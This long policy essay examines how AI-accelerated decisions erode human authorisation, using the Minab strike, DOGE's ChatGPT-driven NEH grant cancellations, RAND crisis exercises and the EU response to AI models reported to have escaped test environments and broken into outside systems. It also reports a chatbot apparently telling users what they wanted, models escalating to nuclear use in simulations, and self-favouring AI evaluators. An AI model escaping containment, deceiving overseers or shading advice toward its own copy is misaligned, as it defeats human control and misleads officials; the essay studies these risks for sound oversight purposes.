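In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few streets away. Its officers had used poor methods to locate the agency, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target but failed to stop the attack. The mistake looks very much like the one in Minab, although nobody used anything like Maven.

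Defenders of AI-assisted targeting can fairly argue that a tired analyst with paper maps can also miss a fence. If software makes fewer mistakes than people, requiring slower human work could kill more civilians.

But the number of wrongful strikes depends on how many targets a military attacks as well as how often it is wrong. Suppose that people working without AI could attack 100 targets a day and got 2% of them wrong, which would be two wrongful strikes. If AI halved the error rate but allowed 1,000 targets a day, there would be ten. These error rates are invented, but CSIS reports the tenfold increase in targets. At that pace, AI would have to cut the error rate by more than 90% to reduce wrongful strikes. A faster campaign might end sooner and so attack fewer targets in total, but US forces still attacked about 340 targets a day on average over the first 38 days.

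There is little public evidence that Maven has made targeting safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found no sign that it had reduced harm to civilians. The military has not said which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed to any particular death. Better detection protects civilians only if someone also works out who has been detected. In a 2019 raid in Syria that Shabibi describes, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A helicopter attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected that claim.

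AI could do more of that work by comparing every target record with a recent satellite image and a public map, and rejecting any site that had been fenced off or listed as a school. Such a check might have caught the error at Minab in seconds. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It could have done this before the war. The military used most of the time AI saved to attack more targets, but it could have used some of that time to check each one.

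### When approval becomes nominal

A signature shows only that a person had the opportunity to refuse. To tell whether approval was a real decision, an investigator would first look at how much time the reviewer had for each target. If it takes ten minutes to open a recent image, compare it with the record and look for civilians nearby, a reviewer with 14 minutes per target has enough time to do so, but one with seven does not. Approval given in less time than a minimal check takes is nominal, however skilled or careful the reviewer is.

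Having enough time does not help reviewers who see only the machine's recommendation. They need at least one source that the recommendation did not rely on, such as a recent satellite image when the recommendation relied on an old database entry. They must also be free to refuse, and a refusal must stop the strike.

A low refusal rate is hard to interpret, because reviewers may have approved everything without looking or the recommendations may have been good. Airport security deals with a similar problem by using software that inserts fake images of weapons into the scans of real bags, so supervisors can see how many the screeners catch. A military could likewise plant 20 false targets among 1,000 and remove any that reviewers approve before they go further. Reviewers who normally catch half of all mistakes would miss all 20 only about once in a million times, so missing all 20 would show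 that their approval meant very little. The test takes almost no time, and a government could publish the results without revealing any real targets.

By these standards, the Minab strike seems to have involved two decisions. If Cohen's sources are right, senior commanders knew that many records were old and chose to use them anyway. That was a real decision to accept a risk to civilians, and those commanders can answer for it. The approval of the school as a target was probably nominal, because whoever gave it had apparently not seen the analyst's note or a recent picture, and so did not know what they were approving.

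This distinction affects who is responsible. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on a junior officer who had a few minutes and a false record to work with. The people who set the pace, cut the number of reviewers and bypassed the warnings had more time and more information. The law may be able to hold them responsible. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the recklessness that some war crimes require, so "the system recommended it" would be a weak defence.

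### Who has answered for the strike

The military identified the missile as American within a week, but the public accounting has been much slower. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April, and Central Command then held on to it. As of early July, leaders had also not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that review, and that the delay came from examining failures that went back years. Another of Cohen's sources said that both inquiries could have gone ahead together, and that leaders feared another embarrassment like the one in 2025, when an intelligence assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The head of the agency that wrote that assessment later lost his job.

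About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings, and Kaine set a deadline of 14 August for answers about why the school had stayed on the list. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked when the report would be published. Bloomberg then reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections (described in DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). If that is right, voters chose a new Congress without seeing the official account of the war's deadliest known mistake.

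By late October, almost eight months after the strike, the government had not formally accepted responsibility or publicly named anyone who would face consequences. Consequences may still follow, as the CIA took 11 months to dismiss one officer and reprimand six others for the Belgrade bombing. But President Clinton apologised for that bombing within days, while Trump told Fox News in July that there might never be "a conclusive report" on Minab.

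## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT: speed without an emergency

In the spring of 2025, two US officials used ChatGPT to speed up a decision about which humanities grants to cancel. Unlike American commanders in the Iran war, they could not say they were fighting an enemy, and the decision could easily have waited. Grantees sued, and the officials had to explain under oath what they had done. The federal judge, McMahon (2026), set out the evidence at length in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* and ruled the cancellations unlawful.

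### Two officials and a chatbot

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums, archives and documentaries. By law, a council of humanities experts normally makes a recommendation on each application before the chair decides. The agency rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, where the grantee had broken the terms.

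In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In response, NEH staff rated every grant awarded since January 2021 for its links to DEI, as high, medium, low or not applicable. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that Trump had created to cut spending, then sent in Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before.

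Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". After meeting the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox turned to the grants that staff had rated not applicable. Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", requesting a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT or know how it interpreted the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

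Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet as "DEI rationales", combined them with the staff ratings and drew up a list of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, received the list without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he wrote that projects with no DEI component should keep their money, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Between 1 and 3 April DOGE sent more than 1,400 cancellation notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. This went beyond nominal approval, because McDonald had objected to some of the cancellations and was overruled.

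The notices described the cancellations as urgent and cited "exceptional circumstances" as the reason for skipping the usual warning. Nothing in McMahon's account of the evidence resembles an emergency. Fox had told McDonald of "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh called that message a "time pressure tactic" and testified that the White House had applied no pressure. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their grants, but the president had set that deadline and could have extended it. Waiting would have cost the government some further payments on the projects, from money Congress had already provided.

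A proper review would not have taken long. At an hour per application, five people could have read 1,400 of them in seven weeks.

### Thirteen months to a remedy

DOGE took 21 days from its first meeting with the agency's leaders to cancel most of the grants. The judgment against it came 400 days later. The court filing dates come from two Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse case histories, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* and *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

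| Period | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March to 2 April 2025 | 21 | DOGE reviews and cancels the grants |
| 2 April to 1 May | 29 | Scholarly associations prepare the first lawsuit |
| 1 May to 25 July | 85 | Both sides argue over temporary relief |
| 25 July to 6 March 2026 | 224 | Grantees try to find out how DOGE chose the grants |
| 6 March to 7 May | 62 | Both sides ask for judgment, and McMahon rules |

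Getting evidence took more than half of the 400 days. The government at first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned the keyword searches or ChatGPT. A government shutdown then stopped the case in October. In December McMahon ordered a full search, and in January the government handed over about 3,700 more documents. It withheld others until February, when McMahon wrote "I am quite tired of your discovery disputes" and told it to produce them by Monday, even if Monday was a public holiday. If officials had written down at the start how they chose the grants, the case could have ended months sooner.

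The temporary order of July 2025 suspended the cancellations and stopped the agency from giving the money to anyone else, but it did not make the agency pay. The final ruling did not order immediate payment either, because claims for money under government contracts usually belong in a different court. Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reports that the agency was offering to reinstate grants by 30 June 2026. The government appealed on 6 July, and the appeal was still open in late August.

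The ruling came too late for some people to recover what they had lost. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 NEH grant to write a book about a temple theft, on condition that she take a year's leave from teaching. The grant period ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at a historical society that depended on the agency's money. The court also dismissed claims about the closure of the agency's offices and programmes, and the associations are pursuing those claims in a separate appeal, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

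### Who had decided

The government said McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made it, and that Congress had never given DOGE any power over these grants. An executive order could not give DOGE that power, because a president cannot reassign powers that Congress has assigned by law. In another case, government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory", which would exempt it from freedom-of-information requests. McMahon used that statement against the government, since an adviser has no authority to cancel a grant.

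Under this holding, having a human in the loop is not enough if the law assigns the decision to someone else. The holding does not forbid McDonald, or any other chair, from consulting ChatGPT.

McMahon also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A new administration may decide what kinds of work to fund in future. But NEH grants support other people's scholarship, not the government's own message, so officials may not withdraw a grant because they dislike its viewpoint. The government replied that it has no duty to subsidise speech, and cited cases in which the Supreme Court had upheld limits on funding. McMahon answered that Congress had set the limits in those cases. Here Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", and DOGE had treated that diversity as a reason to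 cancel grants. McMahon found further violations in cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, and in using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel.

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had classified the grants by viewpoint. McMahon compared this defence to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and wrote that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once officials adopt them. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT.

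That principle partly answers the worry of Engin and colleagues that responsibility disappears when a chain of decisions ends in a machine, because the court placed responsibility on the people who used the machine. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the principle an important precedent that could help people challenge similar decisions at other agencies. But it is one trial court's view, which other judges need not follow, and the appeal could overturn it. The principle also makes the government answerable without punishing any individual. Fox and Cavanaugh had to testify, and the plaintiffs put videos of their testimony on YouTube, but the court ordered no damages against them.

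### Which faults came from the AI

| Fault | ChatGPT's part in it | Unlawful without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE decided in place of the chair | None | Yes |
| Officials targeted grants awarded under President Biden | None | Yes |
| Officials targeted views they associated with DEI | Extended the search to grants that staff had cleared | Yes |
| Officials used race, sex, religion and similar traits as grounds | Added hundreds of cases to those from the keyword search | Yes |
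| Many labels were absurd or inconsistent | Main source, along with the vague question | Unclear, because the court did not need to decide |

The absurd labels attracted most of the ridicule. ChatGPT linked DEI to a whaling museum, an edition of ancient Roman laws and old tapes of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also linked DEI to a series of talks on Chinese American veterans, but not to a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers Fox wanted. That is plausible, since chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the ruling cites no test of it. The prompt's wording alone may explain the labels, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity.

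A better model with a proper definition of DEI would have spared the whaling museum. It would also have more reliably identified projects that did express the disfavoured views, making the discrimination more thorough. Greater accuracy is an improvement only if the government is allowed to do what it is using the tool for.

The labels may also have changed the outcome for few grants. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Some 1,057 of the cancelled grants had a DEI label, and DOGE cancelled roughly 420 others without one. An answer of "no" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection. The chatbot mainly provided a written justification for each of a thousand decisions, in almost no time.

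Those justifications later helped the grantees. They remained in the spreadsheets, where a judge could read that ChatGPT had classified a documentary about a massacre as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. But officials' messages on the app Signal had been automatically deleted. If Fox had skimmed the descriptions and typed "yes" or "no", the discrimination might have been harder to prove.

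### Why American agencies are slow on purpose

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a regulation must usually publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, consider the comments and explain its final choice. People harmed by the regulation can then sue, and judges can strike it down if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible explanation. Congress accepted the delay because it was giving unelected officials so much power. Publishing reasons makes officials accountable, and comments and lawsuits let people contest their decisions.

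The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but 30 to 60 days is common. Once a regulation is final, at least another 30 days normally pass before it takes effect.

DOGE did not break the rule on public comment, because the Act exempts matters relating to grants. But as McMahon noted in her July 2025 opinion, *NEH Order 7 25 2025* (2025), the agency had awarded the grants under regulations on which affected communities could comment, and only the agency's own grants office could change an award's funding. DOGE bypassed that office. Federal regulations also let grantees object to certain cancellations, but this is of little use when the cancellation is already in effect and every letter gives the same reasons.

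The requirement to give sensible reasons applies to grants, and the grantees argued that DOGE had broken it. McMahon did not rule on that claim. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court suggest that such claims about grants may belong in the court that hears contract disputes, and it is unclear whether DOGE counts as an agency under the Act. The grantees had to win on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. If the agency's chair had cancelled a grant on the chair's own authority, for a silly but politically neutral reason, the grantee might have found it much harder to get a remedy.

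### When an agency may skip the wait

The Administrative Procedure Act's exception for emergencies lets an agency skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause" to think that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must publish that finding with its reasons. Many agencies then invite comments after the regulation has taken effect, so part of the human time in M, the minimum for authorisation and challenge, comes after the measure.

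Courts read the exception narrowly and ask what harm the delay would have done. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), an appeals court accepted that, after the attacks of 11 September, aviation officials could not wait for public comments before adopting a rule to remove the licences of pilots they considered security threats. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court threw out an emergency rule that helped one engine maker sell engines that broke pollution limits. The company had chosen a technology that did not meet the standard in time, and the judges refused to treat "the folly of its own choices" as an emergency.

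Agencies still use the exception heavily. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major regulations without a prior proposal between 2003 and 2010, most often by claiming good cause. Agencies did not always respond to the comments they collected afterwards. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, arguing that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest. This argument applies even when there is no emergency, and it lets an agency decide the disputed question of whether a rule is unlawful before anyone can comment.

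The grant cancellations would fail this test by a wide margin. DOGE made no finding that delay would cause harm, and the pressure it mentioned was invented. The test is useful because it requires evidence of a specific harm that would have happened during the weeks of waiting, which officials in a hurry find difficult to fake.

### Regulations drafted in minutes

AI could soon make the wait for comments on proposed rules much more conspicuous by shortening the time it takes to draft them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and wanted proposals to go from idea to White House review within 30 days. The stated aim was rules that were good enough, not perfect. Drafting had previously taken months or years.

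Suppose drafting a rule used to take a year, followed by 60 days of public comment and a 30-day wait before the rule takes effect. Leaving out White House review and the time for answering comments, the total is 455 days, and the comment period and the wait make up 20% of it. If drafting falls to 30 days, the total is 120 days and their share rises to 75%. If drafting falls to 20 minutes, they make up nearly all of the total. An impatient administration would then see public comment as the main obstacle.

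Faster drafting is a reason to insist on public comment, because an agency that can use AI to write rules quickly should find it harder to claim that it has no time for comments. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination for many health workers without taking comments first, partly because winter was approaching. Opponents pointed out that officials had spent two months preparing the rule, but the Court did not think that taking this long over a 73-page document disproved the urgency. If AI had written a sound draft in a day, the government could have taken comments for 30 days and still finished sooner.

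A comment period of the same length can also become less useful when a department publishes more proposals at once. An environmental group with two lawyers, for example, would have about 86 working days between them in a 60-day comment period. That allows about 21 days for each proposal if the department has four open, but only about two if AI lets it publish forty. Reviewers at Central Command had the same difficulty when Maven multiplied the number of targets. The group could use AI to read the proposals and write its comments, and the department could use AI to sort and answer them. Both sides would save time, but an official might sign a response to objections that no one at the department had considered.

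### Applying this law to AI

Caputo (2025) proposes that governments apply the principles of administrative law when they delegate decisions to AI. The system should have a limited purpose and a guiding principle, it should produce reasons, and the public should be able to participate. The guiding principle resembles the "intelligible principle" that the Supreme Court has, since 1928, required Congress to provide when it hands power to an agency.

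DOGE asked ChatGPT only whether each project related to DEI, but it used the answers for the much larger task of helping decide which projects would lose their money. Fox never defined DEI, so there was no guiding principle. A definition would have had to account for Congress's instruction that the agency support some of the same subjects.

ChatGPT gave a one-sentence reason for every answer, based on short descriptions, and these reasons went into the spreadsheet without any serious check. The grantees did not receive them. Their letters all gave the same explanation, which cited the president's agenda. A careless auditor might still have counted the requirement to give reasons as met, but reasons are worth requiring only if someone can reject a bad one before it takes effect and the affected person can see it. The public had no part in the process.

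An auditor using Caputo's conditions could have spotted most of these failures in an afternoon in March 2025, before anyone lost a grant, whereas the court ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. But the cancellations would have been unlawful even if DOGE had met all four conditions, with a precise definition of DEI, a careful explanation for each grant and a month of public comment. DOGE had no power to cancel the grants, and the Constitution forbids punishing a viewpoint. Caputo's conditions concern how to delegate a decision, so someone must first establish that the person delegating it has the right to make it.

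Public participation is also the condition that a real emergency would strain most. An agency with 30 days can ask for comments on how it plans to use an AI system, but one with only three hours would need to have asked before the emergency began.

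## Simulated AI emergencies: what officials and AI advisers did

An emergency caused by AI could leave officials especially little time to respond, because the AI might act within seconds and officials might need other AI systems to understand what was happening. No government has had to handle a large emergency of this kind. The closest evidence comes from exercises in which officials respond to an invented crisis, and from the European Commission's handling of some smaller, real incidents in 2026.

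### The exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. In the American versions, ten to 16 people usually play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president in a security crisis. After an expert briefs them, they discuss options prepared by their staff and recommend a response. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they recommend another response. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs.

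*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a simulation in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it already and asks the US government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

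European officials played a different scenario in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

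Not all the American players were officials. Of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four runs was played entirely by officials, and another had one official among its 12 players.

### What held the players up

In Robot Insurgency, players struggled to choose a response before they knew who was attacking. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread. They could hardly do both, and a plan for the wrong attacker could have made the crisis worse, so a faster plan would not have helped them much. AI might speed up the search through network records, but players noted that the government would have to get much of that information from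 the companies that own or run the networks.

Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These measures can begin before investigators have established who is responsible. But some are drastic, and players did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut down only those, or how much economic damage a shutdown would do.

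Technical claims caused similar trouble. Players in Two Moonshots had to judge whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had already reached it, as the company claimed while asking for help. In Europe, players had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they had to rely on its developer's voluntary risk assessments, which Shamir and colleagues call potentially biased.

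The European officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem. Shamir and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds beforehand. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when an AI system escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments and developers disagree about the best warning signs. In the virus scenario, players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

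Most of these delays occur during detection and analysis, before anyone asks for the authority to act. In that respect, the exercises resemble Britain's response in early 2020 more than Congress's in 2008.

Players who thought the government had the least time were also, in effect, the readiest to bypass normal procedure. In Two Moonshots, players' recommendations depended on how long they thought the government had, which depended in turn on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an important advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Predd and colleagues wrote that carrying this out would have meant "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes". They link time to procedure through this belief in a first-mover advantage and did not measure the link directly.

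That belief was a judgement about a technology that did not yet exist. An adviser who tells a president that only ten days remain therefore influences both which policy the government chooses and which procedures it keeps. Scheuerman worried that leaders might exaggerate emergencies to gain power, and a company asking for public support could have a similar motive to exaggerate.

### What a two-hour game cannot show

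In a two-hour game with 13 players, each has about nine minutes to speak, less any time taken by briefings. The two turns of Robot Insurgency are set a week apart, and the second briefing names the culprit, so the game cannot show how long identifying the culprit would take. The designers also made attribution difficult on purpose, so it is unsurprising that players struggled with it. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs and identified the key issues from their own observations and notes. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

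The larger problem for legitimacy is that the players were a committee of senior officials or a cabinet, and nobody played a legislature, a court or the owner of a data centre. The exercises therefore give almost no information about L, the time for authorisation and challenge. Still, in two of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, players discussed security and civil rights when considering whether to build shutdown switches into products. Players also discussed the public's reaction in two runs, and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

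RAND could add the missing congressional stage fairly cheaply by having a second group play congressional leaders, who would receive the committee's plan and decide whether to authorise it. RAND could then time how long the group needed before they could explain the plan in their own words, which would give a rough first measurement of the minimum time needed for consent.

Other exercises have found some of the same problems. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which players explore possible AI futures, and emphasised that AI races are destabilising and that companies' interests are hard to align with national ones. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants had to verify ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards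 that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. These findings support RAND's, but less strongly than independent findings would, because the exercises draw on similar experts and assumptions.

### The European Commission and the escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, faced a small, real version of the problem. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address serious risks, including AI acting outside human control.

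OpenAI's disclosure was public by 22 July, when Pană (2026) reported it in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*. The days below are counted from that date.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 8 | Anthropic discloses its incidents |
| 31 July | 9 | Commission officials say they are in talks with both companies |
| 2 August | 11 | Commission gains powers to enforce the rules for advanced models |
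| 10 August | 19 | Detailed rules for evaluations and fines enter into force |
| By 26 August | 35 | Commission sends its first formal requests for information, without naming the recipients |
| 9 October | 79 | Independent experts hold a special meeting on loss of control |
| By 14 October | 84 | Commission sends formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | 135 | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |
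| 6 December | 137 | No formal proceedings have opened |

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to an official quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet use the Act to compel them to provide more information. When those powers began, it first asked some leading developers about their general practices. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the topics as protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring how people use the models after release.

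The requests about the incidents took longer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged them insufficient. The Office then asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that independent experts contributed some of the questions. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

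| Period | Days | What the Commission was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July to 2 August | 11 | Talking to the companies without powers to enforce the Act |
| 2 August to 14 October | 73 | Asking general questions, reading voluntary documents and preparing specific requests |
| 14 October to 6 December | 53 | Waiting for replies and assessing them |

Much of this time was spent getting information from the two companies that the Commission might later investigate, and none of it on a parliamentary vote. AI could have helped officials read the documents, but not made them more complete. Staffing may also have mattered. Agence Europe reported before the powers began that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people.

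The 137 days mainly show how slowly a regulator can hold a company to account, rather than how quickly it can respond to an emergency, because the companies were reporting past events. The European Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence suggests an infringement at first sight. Before the Commission imposes a fine, however, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

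The fast route might be hardest to use when it is most needed. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the summer's tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Until that dispute is settled, even a prima facie finding against a company that is only testing a model could be open to challenge. Keeping a model off the market would also achieve little if it had already copied itself onto rented computers. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

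The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. The Act requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay, but does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI filed a report about agents that had taken control of a German website, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. If a company does not report an escape, the response time may not start until someone else notices the damage.

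### Language models in simulated wars

Human experts briefed the players in Robot Insurgency, so the exercise does not show how an AI adviser would behave. Researchers have studied this more directly by putting language models into simulated international crises, usually as leaders rather than advisers.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models each ran eight imaginary countries over 14 turns. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

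*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated the same kinds of teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the results varied with the choice of model and the instructions. When a model simulated a discussion among team members, the members agreed more easily than real people would. A government that asks one model to play a panel of advisers may therefore get what looks like a debate but contains little disagreement.

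Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

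At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked further escalation more often than compliance.

GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when games had a deadline, and won 75% of them. It was cautious in games without a fixed end and won none. In a crisis, officials would normally tell an AI system how long they have. If they overstate the urgency, the system may recommend more drastic action, which would then seem to confirm that the situation is urgent. People may have the same weakness, since the players in Two Moonshots who saw a race to be first also wanted more aggressive action.

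Payne's escalation rate does not measure how often AI would start a nuclear war. The sample was only 21 games. Because the games had winners, the models may have tried to win instead of protecting a population, and they may also have treated the crisis as fiction. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show whether human leaders would have been more restrained. Advising a president is also a different task from playing one, and a president can refuse a model's advice, though automation bias makes that less likely.

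AI companies have released newer models since Payne's study, which may behave differently. A government therefore needs to test the version it plans to use, with the instructions it plans to give. It could describe the same crisis with two days to decide and then with two months, and check whether the recommendation changes for a good reason, such as the shorter deadline ruling out slow options. A recommendation to attack that appears only when the deadline is short deserves much closer examination.

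### When the adviser is part of the problem

In an AI emergency, unlike a bank failure or an epidemic, officials also have to consider whether the system causing the crisis has tampered with the advice they receive. The epidemic models of 2020 could be wrong, but they did not carry this risk. An AI adviser might be a copy of the escaped system, a closely related model, or a product of the company that lost control.

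That company would probably understand the system better than anyone in government. Players in Robot Insurgency recognised that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, and thought the government might need to partner with them. But the company might face fines, lawsuits and the loss of its main product, which would give it a reason to understate the danger. It could do so without lying, by choosing which records to share and which explanation to put first. If its own AI system also advised the government, officials might mistake the company's account and the system's advice for independent sources.

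Governments already depend on suppliers that they may have to investigate. The US military used Claude in its targeting system during the Iran war, a few months before Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations. This shows how a government could need a company's help just when it should be questioning that company most closely, though it does not show that the military received bad advice.

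A government can also have a conflict of interest. In the European exercises, the state had publicly supported FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Ministers in that position might welcome reassuring advice from the company's AI.

The adviser could also mislead officials without any commercial motive. Two copies of a model have the same training, so they may overlook the same evidence. They may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to score their own summaries higher than human judges thought they deserved. Those models are old, and preferring a summary is very different from helping an escaped copy, but the finding is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of another copy of itself.

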